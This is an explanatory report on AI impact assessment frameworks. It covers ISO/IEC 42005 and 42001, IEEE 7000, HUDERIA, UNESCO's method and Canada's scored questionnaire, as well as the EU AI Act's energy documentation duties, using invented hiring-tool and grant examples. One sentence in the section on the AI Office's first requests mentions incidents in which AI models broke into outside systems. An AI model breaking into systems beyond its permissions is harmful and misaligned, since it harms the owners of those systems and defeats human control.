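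ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, and organisations cannot be certified against it (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). A summary by the law firm CMS, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, sometimes uses "must" where the standard uses "should", so a client could mistake the advice for an obligation.

The organisation first decides when to assess. In the final draft of January 2025, which has the same main clauses as the published standard, ISO/IEC (2025) advised organisations to consider a new assessment after changes in, for example:

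- the intended use or the users;
- the data, the type or complexity of the system, or its performance;
- the environment in which the system operates;
- the law, contracts, internal policies or customers' expectations.

The organisation should complete the new assessment before it makes the change. Article 27 of the AI Act is less strict, because it leaves the deployer to judge whether its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) needs an update. A software team could add the ISO list to its release checklist, so that new training data always leads to a new assessment.

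An organisation with dozens of systems can screen them with a short version of the assessment and reserve the full one for those it considers "high-risk", a term it should define in writing. Its definition need not match the AI Act's, so a company that has to comply with the Act would be better off using a different term.

The organisation next sets the scope of the assessment, which can be a whole system or one component. If several AI systems are connected, the organisation should consider assessing them together. For example, one model might read CVs, another rank the applicants and a third schedule interviews. An applicant experiences all three as one decision, and assessing each model separately could miss an error in the first that prevents the third from scheduling someone's interview.

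The organisation also assigns responsibilities, including who contacts people who can contribute. The draft's examples of such people include labour representatives, researchers, sales staff and lawyers. The organisation then sets thresholds for "sensitive" uses, which can seriously harm people or society, and "restricted" uses, which laws, contracts or its own policies limit. According to CMS, it should document what happens when a use crosses a threshold, such as referring the matter to a more senior manager.

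The assessor describes the system's intended and unintended uses. Foreseeable misuse is use that the developer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A recruiter who treats a ranking as the final decision fits this definition. An applicant who hides keywords in white text on a CV arguably does not, because applicants are not the intended users of a hiring tool. A provider should still test for hidden keywords, because the AI Act's definition covers predictable human behaviour in general.

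CMS lists topics for benefits and harms, including fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and environmental effects. The assessor estimates the size and likelihood of each impact. Someone then approves the assessment, and the organisation monitors the system and reviews the assessment periodically.

The next table applies the documentation topics to an invented tool that ranks applicants for bookkeeping jobs.

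| Topic | Entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose and intended use | Rank applicants so that recruiters can shortlist 20 for each vacancy |
| Unintended use | Choose which current bookkeepers to dismiss |
| Data | Twelve years of applications and hiring decisions; few applicants over 55 |
| Algorithms and models | A language model that extracts jobs and dates from CVs; a ranking model |
| Deployment environment | Two countries and two languages; each recruiter handles 40 vacancies |
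| Interested parties | Applicants and recruiters; also applicants' families and a trade union |
| Benefits | Applicants hear back in two days instead of three weeks |
| Harms | People with unusual careers lose chances; the employer needs fewer junior recruiters; the models use electricity |
| Failures and foreseeable misuse | The language model overlooks a job; recruiters read only the top of the list |
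| Measures | Recruiters also read a random sample of low-ranked CVs; applicants can correct the extracted data |

The provider would normally leave the recruiters' jobs and the electricity out of its risk file under Article 9. They belong here because ISO/IEC 42005 covers impacts on society, and its introduction mentions both environmental harm and "unwanted reductions in workforce".

Article 27 does not require the deployer to record benefits. Recording them helps an organisation compare the tool with its previous way of hiring, which may also have been slow and biased. But it could also tempt an assessor to treat a small benefit to thousands of applicants as offsetting a serious harm to a few dozen. A faster reply does not compensate someone the tool wrongly rejected, so the assessor should list benefits and harms separately and note who is affected by each.

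### ISO/IEC 42001: making the organisation do it

ISO/IEC 42001 requires any organisation seeking certification to assess the impact of its AI. Its text is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), an identical national edition. The organisation must define a process for assessing the consequences of its AI for individuals, groups and societies. It must do the assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes, keep the results and consider them in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out these assessments, and one of its annexes links the two standards.

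The guidance on societal impact in ISO/IEC 42001 covers more than the Act's high-risk requirements. Its examples include greenhouse gas emissions, employment, access to loans, elections, healthcare and culture. An organisation may omit controls listed in the standard's annex, including the one on societal impacts, if it justifies the omission in a "statement of applicability". The main text still requires a certified company to assess consequences for societies, although the assessment could be as short as a paragraph.

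An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides little information about any particular system. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) argues that the standard governs whether an organisation has an impact assessment procedure, "not what a model does when tested". This is slightly too harsh, because the standard includes controls for testing. Its guidance advises organisations that choose fairness as an objective to build it into requirements, data collection, training and testing. An auditor can therefore ask for test results. But the organisation chooses its own objectives and acceptable error rates, so a certified company could still sell a hiring tool that most people would consider unfair.

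The standard also defines risk differently from the AI Act. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, whereas the Act counts only harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the definitions incompatible, because the Act concerns harm to people outside the company and ISO's definition concerns the company's own objectives. The conflict is manageable in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. A note also allows the organisation to use another definition of risk, such as the one in the product safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which, like the Act's, combines the probability and severity of harm. A provider that wants a single risk process for both purposes should adopt that definition from the start.

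Even then, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes, certification does not automatically mean compliance with the Act.

### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, published IEEE 7000-2021 in September 2021 as a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. The process starts with the people a system will affect, whereas an impact assessment usually starts with a system that someone has already proposed. The standard grew out of Ethically Aligned Design, an initiative that IEEE has led since 2016, according to the *Comparative study* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

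The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The team describes how people will use the planned system and lists everyone it could affect, including those who will never touch it.
2. It asks these stakeholders about the system's good and bad consequences, its effect on people's character, and the duties or principles at stake. These questions come from three traditions in moral philosophy: utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. The team can add questions from local traditions.
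3. It groups the answers into a few core values and ranks them. Management has to stand behind the ranking.
4. For each important value, it writes "ethical value requirements", which state what the organisation or the system must do to respect that value.
5. It turns these into system requirements that engineers can build and test, with the most care where a failure would do the most damage.
6. It records each decision in a "value register", so that a reader can trace a feature back to a value, and keeps stakeholders informed.

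IEEE 7000 gives the team a way to find out what "fair" should mean for its product, but it does not explain how to design a fair algorithm.

Suppose the team behind the hiring tool uses this process before it builds anything. It consults applicants, recruiters, a trade union and a carers' association. The association's members say employers reject them because they stopped work for two years to look after a parent. The recruiters reply that bookkeepers need to know the current tax rules, and someone who has been away may not. The team ranks both concerns highly and looks for a design that addresses both. It decides to test applicants' knowledge of tax rules instead of guessing it from the dates on a CV.

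| Step | Entry in the value register |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Applicants who took a career break to care for someone |
| Value | Fairness to carers |
| Ethical value requirement | A career break must not lower an applicant's chances |
| System requirement R-12 | In 1,000 pairs of test CVs that differ only in a 24-month break, the break may cost the applicant a place on the shortlist in at most 20 pairs |
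| Design | Remove the input "months since last job"; add a ten-minute quiz on current tax rules |
| Test | First prototype: 140 pairs, fail. Second prototype: 7 pairs, pass |

"A career break must not lower an applicant's chances" cannot be tested as written because it does not specify how long the break is, which applicants to compare or how much difference matters. R-12 specifies all three, so two engineers who run the test on the same CVs should agree on whether the tool passes.

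Because R-12 is so precise, it does not cover someone who was away for ten years. It also cannot detect a problem with the quiz, because both CVs in a pair receive the same quiz score. Real carers may score lower if they have had no time to follow changes in tax law. The team should show the new design to the carers' association, and perhaps let applicants study the rules before the quiz.

Women take more of these breaks than men in most countries, so a penalty for breaks could also be indirect sex discrimination. The same test result could go into the hazard log under Article 9. Comparing men's and women's scores might have shown that something was wrong, but not that the CV gap was the cause. The team learned that from the carers, and it would probably have kept the input if it had invited only recruiters and managers.

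Many practitioners find the move from value to requirement difficult. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, cite a survey in which respondents had particular trouble turning ethics requirements into design measures. In early pilots of their own training, participants also struggled to connect an ethical problem with the relevant requirement. The sessions used ALTAI, the EU's voluntary questionnaire, not IEEE 7000, but step 4 of the IEEE process needs the same skill. Prégent and Grinbaum now give participants a list of technical and organisational measures, and ask them to justify their choice and discuss its side effects. A team new to IEEE 7000 could use such a list between steps 4 and 5.

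### HUDERIA and UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, developed HUDERIA to assess effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It accompanies the Council's 2024 convention on AI, but using it is voluntary. The assessor starts with a "context-based risk analysis", which examines the system's purpose, design and place of use and considers early on whether AI suits the problem at all. The assessor then consults the people affected and rates each impact by how serious, reversible and likely it is and how many people it affects. Finally, the assessor plans how to reduce the harm, and repeats the assessment as circumstances change.

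HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law. If a justice ministry used a similar hiring tool to shortlist judges, an assessor would have to consider whether the people controlling the ranking could influence the courts, even if the tool treated every candidate equally. A FRIA would address that question only through an individual right, such as the right to an independent tribunal.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023 to put its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into practice. The assessment is mainly for public bodies that buy AI. Its first part covers the project as a whole, including whether the public body could reach its goal without an algorithm. The second part goes through UNESCO's principles one by one. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) lists these principles, which include sustainability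 and "awareness and literacy" as well as more familiar ones such as fairness and privacy.

Literacy and publicity get more attention in UNESCO's method than in the others. A town that wanted to buy the hiring tool would have to consider whether residents can understand the tool's role. UNESCO also wants information about the system and its development to be public, whereas ISO/IEC 42005 lets the organisation decide what to share and with whom. The town would also have to explain why a structured interview would not be enough. Article 27 does not require this explanation, though the question is worth asking before any purchase.

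### Do the standards help?

Züger and colleagues, who developed an audit called the Impact-AI method with its own interview questions, criticise ISO/IEC 42005 for naming the topics of an assessment without formulating concrete questions. Annex E of the standard contains a template of about seven pages, which CMS describes as detailed. Its headings in the final draft, such as "Intended uses" and "Impact of AI system failure", follow the topics of the main text. An experienced assessor can work from such headings, but a junior developer working on a recruitment system may write only "wrong ranking" under "Impact of AI system failure". A better prompt would be "Who loses an interview if the system misreads a date, and how would they find out?" Each organisation will have to write such questions for its own products.

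There is little evidence on whether the standards improve systems. ITU compared how eight organisations, including ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Council of Europe, deal with human rights in their work. From documents and conversations with staff in September and October 2025, it concluded that there is limited evidence of existing guidance being used in practice. It mentions that Vienna has used IEEE's frameworks in its digital strategy, but gives no figures on results. Comparing development teams would be more informative. Researchers could give several teams the same brief for a hiring tool, have half follow IEEE 7000, and count the serious harms each team finds and fixes.

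Companies also have little commercial reason to use the standards. In *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, techUK concedes that such assessments are hard to tie to commercial need, and that profit-focused companies often misunderstand and fear human rights. As a trade association for technology companies, techUK has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem. Customers could give companies a commercial reason by asking for a completed assessment before signing a contract.

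### Using the standards for the AI Act

A provider can still use ISO/IEC 42005 as part of its own method, provided it justifies the choice as the draft of EN 18286 requires. *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds the standard closer in spirit than ISO/IEC 42001 to the Act's concern with fundamental rights, but leaves open whether using it would help a provider meet some of the Act's requirements.

The overlap is clearer for a deployer that has to carry out a FRIA, because the ISO/IEC 42005 headings on the deployment environment, interested parties, harms and measures correspond to much of Article 27. The standard has no separate heading for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, human oversight or complaints. A city council that has already assessed its hiring tool under the standard would need to add these points when it fills in the Commission's template.

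A supermarket chain does not have to carry out a FRIA, but if it wants to know how the same tool affects its applicants, ISO/IEC 42005 is a reasonable place to start. Its supplier can then use IEEE 7000 to act on the findings.

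## Energy and environmental impact

ISO/IEC 42005 lists environmental harm alongside harm to people, but the AI Act treats the two differently. A provider of a high-risk system must identify, estimate and reduce risks to fundamental rights. The main binding duty on the environment, apart from reporting serious incidents, is to document how much energy a general-purpose AI model consumes. These models, such as large language models, can do many tasks, and other companies build them into their own systems. The Act does not limit their energy use or require anyone to reduce it.

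### What binds, and who sees the result

Four provisions of the 2024 Act deal with energy or environmental sustainability:

| Provision | Does it bind? | Whom? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XI: energy consumption of a general-purpose model | Yes | The model's provider, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
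| Article 40(2): standards on energy and other resources | The Commission must request them; following them is voluntary | Commission | Anyone who buys the standard |
| Article 95: codes of conduct on environmental sustainability | No | Providers and deployers that choose to join | Depends on the code |
| Article 112: review of progress | Yes | Commission | Parliament, Council and the public |

Only Article 53 gives individual companies a duty concerning energy use. Prighter, a firm that represents AI developers in the EU, says the technical documentation includes computing resources, training time and "estimated or known energy consumption". A provider that does not know the energy consumption can work it out from the computing resources, according to the guidance *Energy and resource efficiency* from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

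Annex XIII also uses training energy as a rough indicator of how much computation went into a model, and therefore of how powerful it may be. The Green Software Foundation, which promotes lower-emission software, points out that high energy use alone does not place a model in the more strictly regulated systemic-risk class.

Under Article 40(2), the Commission must ask for standards on reducing a high-risk system's "consumption of energy and of other resources during its lifecycle" and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, complains that the Commission rushed its original request. A standard for high-risk systems would have little legal effect because the Act sets no energy requirement for these systems, so a provider that follows the standard gains no presumption of conformity.

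Article 95 requires the AI Office and the Member States to encourage voluntary codes, which can cover efficient programming, training and use. Article 112 requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on progress with the standards for general-purpose models and to consider whether binding measures are necessary. The Commission will need comparable energy figures from developers to make that judgement.

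### What the Model Documentation Form asks

Most providers that keep such figures will probably record them on the Model Documentation Form. It belongs to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that a provider can sign to show how it complies with the Act. The form has four entries on energy:

- the energy used for training, measured or estimated, in megawatt-hours (MWh);
- the method behind that figure;
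- the amount of computation the model needs for a sample task in inference, which means answering requests;
- the task and the hardware used for that test.

Strictly speaking, the form records floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, though the Green Software Foundation describes it as recording energy consumption during inference. Calculating electricity use from these operations requires knowing how efficiently the hardware runs.

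A provider that cannot estimate the training figure because its cloud or chip supplier withholds critical information may leave the figure out, but must state what is missing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act's binding text.

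According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission told the complainant that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain this answer. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

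Lagodinsky has the better legal argument. A company that rents its chips may well not know how much electricity the data centre uses for cooling, but the Act accepts estimates, and the company can make a rough one from the computing resources it must document anyway. A voluntary code also cannot exempt its signatories from the Act, so the AI Office could still ask them for an estimate.

### From chips to megawatt-hours

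The most reliable method is to read the electricity meters in the data centre. A team without access to them can use software that logs power draw during training, such as CodeCarbon, one of several free tools that Züger and colleagues mention. If nobody logged anything, the team can multiply:

> Energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × data-centre overhead
>
> Emissions = energy × emissions per unit of electricity

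The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computers alone. A value of 1.2 means that cooling and other losses add 20%.

Suppose a company trains a language model on 4,000 chips for 60 days, or 1,440 hours. Each chip has a rated power of 700 watts, the overhead factor is 1.2, and the local grid emits 250 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, or 0.25 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

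> 4,000 × 0.7 kW × 1,440 h = 4,032,000 kWh = 4,032 MWh
>
> 4,032 MWh × 1.2 = 4,838 MWh
>
> 4,838 MWh × 0.25 = 1,210 tonnes of CO2

That would supply about 1,400 households for a year, at 3,500 kWh each. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Energy (MWh) | CO2 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,838 | 1,210 |
| Chips draw 550 watts on average, below their rating | 3,802 | 950 |
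| Count processors, memory and network too: 1,100 watts per chip | 7,603 | 1,901 |
| Older data centre, overhead of 1.5 | 6,048 | 1,512 |
| Failed runs and experiments add 50% | 7,258 | 1,814 |
| Mostly nuclear or hydroelectric grid, 50 g per kWh | 4,838 | 242 |
| Mostly coal-fired grid, 700 g per kWh | 4,838 | 3,387 |

The assumptions can also all raise the estimate or all lower it. With chips at 550 watts, an overhead of 1.1 and the cleanest grid, the estimate is 3,485 MWh of energy and 174 tonnes of emissions. With the complete servers, the older data centre, the extra runs and the coal-fired grid, it is 14,256 MWh and 9,979 tonnes, about four times the energy and 57 times the emissions.

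The form records energy use in megawatt-hours and does not require converting it to emissions, which is the most variable step. This also prevents a company from reporting almost no emissions because it bought renewable energy certificates. But an authority that wants to know the climate impact will have to ask where and when the training took place.

The company can also start from the total computation, as Annex XI allows. Suppose training took 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ per second. At 40% of that speed, training took about 5.76 million chip-hours, which at 700 watts per chip gives roughly the same 4,032 MWh before overhead. At 30%, the figure would be 5,376 MWh. The company has little reason to leave the entry blank, even though the uncertainty is considerable.

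In November 2024 Irina Orssich, who led the Commission's work on AI policy, recalled that during the negotiations "it was hardly possible to measure" AI's energy use and that the Commission could not find a legally measurable formula, according to Euronews. For training energy, the main difficulty is agreeing on what to count. Two companies could report 4,838 and 7,603 MWh for the same training run while both describing their methods honestly.

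Article 53(5) empowers the Commission to settle this by setting measurement and calculation methods. The Commission has commissioned a study that could lead to a common framework and perhaps an energy and emissions label for AI. The study's consultation closed in May 2026 and covered development, training and everyday use, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Until the Commission sets a method, a careful team should report the servers' full energy consumption, give the overhead separately and state whether it counted failed runs.

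### What the figure leaves out

Everyday use of a model can soon consume more energy than its training did. If the hypothetical model answers 100 million requests a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, it uses 30 MWh a day and passes its training total after about 161 days. At 3 watt-hours per request, which long answers might need, it passes that total after about 16 days. Annex XI refers to the energy consumption "of the model", and a reader could reasonably take that to include use. The form's sample task doesn't show how many requests people send, so the AI Office cannot calculate yearly energy use from it.

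The gap has a practical explanation. Once a developer releases a model for download, other companies run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot measure its energy use. This explanation does not apply to a company that serves its model from its own data centres.

Water use is missing too, although many data centres evaporate water for cooling. The EU collects some of this information under separate rules for buildings. The European Commission (2025) describes a European database on the energy performance and water footprint of data centres that use significant amounts of energy. In May 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that data centres account for about 3% of electricity demand and that the Commission is drafting a law on their efficiency (Agence Europe, *European Commission says development of AI, cloud computing and digital infrastructures*).

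Data-centre law is a sensible place for rules on cooling and electricity because meters measure power and water use for whole buildings. But building-level figures do not help a hospital choose between two language models, since one building may run hundreds of programs for different customers. The hospital needs energy and water figures for each model, preferably for a task similar to its own, and the AI Act does not entitle it to them.

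The form also omits the emissions from manufacturing chips and servers. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat estimated these for the open language model BLOOM in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (2023). The final training run used about 433 MWh in France, where the electricity supply emitted only 57 grams of CO2-equivalent per kWh, so powering the active chips emitted about 24.7 tonnes. Including manufacturing and the equipment's idle electricity use raised the total to 50.5 tonnes. Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of the total on a clean grid, so a developer that reports only electricity omits a larger share there.

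Most high-risk systems are not general-purpose models, and their providers have no duty to report energy use. This hardly matters for a credit-scoring model, which a bank's vendor can often train overnight on a single server. It matters more for a system that recognises faces on railway cameras around the clock. If that system kept 500 chips running at 300 watts each, it would use about 1,300 MWh a year before cooling. The provider need not include this figure in the technical file, and the draft risk standard prEN 18228 would not require it either, because the standard covers only harm to people.

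### The first requests for information

The provider keeps the completed form until an authority asks for it. Under the transparency chapter of the code (European Commission, 2025), a request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Recipients must keep the answers confidential. Customers who build on the model are entitled to some documentation, but not to the energy figures.

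The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, the founder of Prighter, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects documentation to be ready, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions under Article 55.

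Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reports that the request to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. It adds that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

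Neither report mentions energy, nor does Mätzler's account of the extra questions. Energy was probably not a priority, though these accounts don't rule out a question about it. Security was a more pressing concern for the AI Office that month, after several incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems.

The copyright requests suggest how the AI Office chooses whom to question. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The AI Office will have to look for missing energy figures on its own initiative, because people outside the company can't notice and report them as they can a missing public summary.

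The AI Office could ask every large developer for two entries, training energy and method, and publish averages that reveal no single company's figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In the most serious cases, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Few AI developers voluntarily publish figures on their environmental impact. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found that ten of the 13 companies it rated disclosed none of the key information on this impact, such as energy use. The finding dates from December 2025, before the AI Office could enforce the duty to document energy use. Enforcement alone will not increase public disclosure, because the documentation is confidential.

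### The Impact-AI method

A city council that wants to know whether an AI project's benefits justify its environmental impact will need to ask the project team directly. The Impact-AI method, which Züger and colleagues developed in Berlin with the non-governmental organisations Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, offers a structure for those conversations. It is an outside audit, mainly for projects that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability, such as software that tracks endangered animals. It doesn't check legal compliance.

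The audit has three phases:

1. The auditors read what the project has published and request its funding details, earlier audits and technical documentation. They talk to independent experts in the field and adapt their questions to the project.
2. They hold at least four interviews. The organisational lead answers questions about the project's governance and sustainability, and the technical lead answers questions about how the AI system works and how sustainable it is. The interviews have 218 questions in total. The auditors can also interview users and people the system affects.
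3. They analyse the transcripts and documents, then rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-step colour scale from green to red.

The environmental questions cover the hardware, the model's size and complexity, energy use, emissions and the materials used in the infrastructure. The auditors also ask what will happen after the system shuts down. These questions go well beyond Annex XI, and the council would learn something even from an answer such as "we never measured it".

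The method also requires a team to explain how its system would produce the promised benefit. Suppose a project monitors peatland, which stores carbon as long as it stays wet, and its computers emit one tonne of CO2 a year. If its warnings keep even one hectare from drying out, the project probably saves more than it emits. But someone has to read the warning and block the drainage ditch, and the auditors would ask who does that. Züger and colleagues think such harms and benefits can only be weighed case by case, since nobody can sensibly calculate a worldwide balance for AI.

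The results so far concern the method more than the projects. Züger and colleagues tested it on an AI project at their own institute and improved the questions that caused problems. They had completed two more audits when they submitted their paper, but the paper doesn't name those projects or give their ratings. Even projects with similar aims, such as supporting democratic processes, needed some different questions. Most questions and all the criteria stayed the same, so they consider the results comparable. They plan to audit 15 projects.

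Ratings may be harder to compare than suggested, because the best and worst cases for each rating have yet to be described, and two auditors could give the same answer different colours. Participation also requires the project's consent, so a team that suspects its energy use is embarrassing can decline. The planned audits could at least show whether teams change anything after a red rating, provided the auditors return a year later.

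Small teams that find 218 questions too many could start with the self-assessment from SustAIn, a German project. Its 19 criteria also cover social, environmental and economic effects, and most need only a yes or no answer. A general ethics toolkit is a less reliable substitute, because a review cited by Hollanek and colleagues found that such toolkits consistently omit values such as environmental sustainability.

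## Canada's scored questionnaire for government algorithms

SustAIn's questions are voluntary. In Canada, federal departments must answer a longer list of mostly closed questions before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The answers produce a score that determines which safeguards the department must provide, and the department publishes the result. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees the federal administration, has required this since 2019 through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive does not bind private companies.

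The questionnaire applies to tools that make or help to make an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as decisions on benefits, permits, entry to Canada and appointments to the public service. The tool doesn't have to be AI. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the immigration department maintains that Chinook, which summarises visa files for officers, is an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions. But the directive also covers technology that only assists an official's judgement, so a spreadsheet that makes no decisions may still need an assessment.

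### From answers to a level

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The Secretariat recommends completing it with a team from several disciplines. Few developers know both how a model handles missing data and what happens to a family during an appeal.

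| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the team reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating; disadvantaged clients; risk that people exploit the system |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities; who built it; who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs; whether it keeps learning in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Type of decision |
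| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and ecosystems; how long they last; whether anyone can reverse them |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information; security; measures against bias |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the team consulted, and when |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality; audit trails; appeals; privacy |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

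The points from the six risk areas make up the raw impact score. Mitigation lowers it only if the team earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which in practice means 62 of the 77. The calculation is:

> Current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80%
>
> Current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% or more
>
> Percentage = current score / 169

A percentage of up to 25 puts the system at Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 at Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 at Level III (high) and 76 or more at Level IV (very high).

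The team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. After that, the department must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### An invented example: grants for adapting homes

Suppose a federal department gives disabled people grants to adapt their homes, for instance with a stairlift. It plans to use a model that recommends approving or refusing each application, and an officer will make the decision. The maximum points and scoring rules below are real, but the system and the points for each answer are invented.

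| Area | Points | Answers that add most |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 13 of 22 | All applicants have a disability |
| System | 9 of 17 | An outside company built the model |
| Algorithm | 9 of 15 | Staff cannot fully explain a recommendation |
| Decision | 6 of 8 | The decision concerns access to a benefit |
| Impact | 25 of 52 | A refusal affects health and independence, and is hard to reverse |
| Data | 28 of 55 | The model uses medical and financial records |
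| **Raw score** | **90 of 169** | |

The team also earns 60 mitigation points, or 78%, which is just too few for the deduction. The current score is therefore 90, or 53%, and the system is at Level III. A few different answers would change the result:

| Change | Raw score | Mitigation | Current score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 90 (53%) | III |
| The team adds an audit trail worth 2 points | 90 | 62 | 76.5 (45%) | II |
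| The team lowers three risk answers by 7 points in total | 83 | 60 | 83 (49%) | II |
| Tests show that the model often fails applicants in remote areas, which adds 3 points | 93 | 60 | 93 (55%) | III |

The audit trail takes 13.5 points off the score because it happens to put the team over the 80% threshold. The deduction lowers any system with a raw score of 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

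The seven points could come from real improvements. The company might supply explanations that staff can understand (3 points), and the department might speed up appeals so that a wrongful refusal has shorter effects (2 points) and is easier to reverse (2 points). But a team could also give the same answers without changing the system. For example, an optimistic project manager might call a refusal reversible because the applicant eventually gets the stairlift, even after waiting six months for an appeal.

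### What each level requires

Each level brings its own duties. The next table follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025, so project teams will find the exact current wording in the latest Appendix C. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

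| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice to clients | Notice, and published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | People can intervene during the process, and a person makes the final decision | As Level III |
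| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses, and a check that staff completed them |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The duty to explain decisions also grows with the impact level. At Level I, the department need only publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must explain a refusal to the person concerned.

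Whatever the system's impact level, a department must have a process for testing the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, and must monitor the outcomes afterwards. It must also consult its lawyers from the concept stage and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

If the grant system drops to Level II, the department no longer has to keep an officer in the process. Removing the officer would change how the system works, so the team would have to update the assessment, and the new answers might well raise the score again. At Level III, engineers have to build human involvement into the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a department using AI agents needs a way to apply the directive's conditions to them. For example, an agent that works through an application in forty steps would need fixed points where it stops and waits for an officer.

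Level I requirements are much lighter. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage the workload of benefit claims lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, but the tool was already at Level I without one, so it needed no peer review or notice.

### How many systems have an assessment

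Departments were slow to start doing the assessments. In February 2021, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that only one assessment, the Treasury Board's own, was public, and that the defence department had failed to do one. Departments had completed only two by then, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* (2021).

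The number of published assessments reached 18 in April 2024, when researchers released a database of hundreds of government uses of AI (CTV News, *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*). The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, found 22 by August. Nearly half came from the immigration department, according to the web version of its study, *AI Governance on the Ground*.

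The government released its own list of federal AI uses in November 2025 (Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies.

Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5%, which is not a reliable compliance rate because the two counts are 15 months apart and the register includes early projects and systems that departments no longer use. Many entries probably need no assessment, because tools such as meeting transcribers make no decisions about people. When CTV News asked about the gap in 2024, the government replied that the directive requires an assessment where AI can have significant impacts, such as in helping to make administrative decisions.

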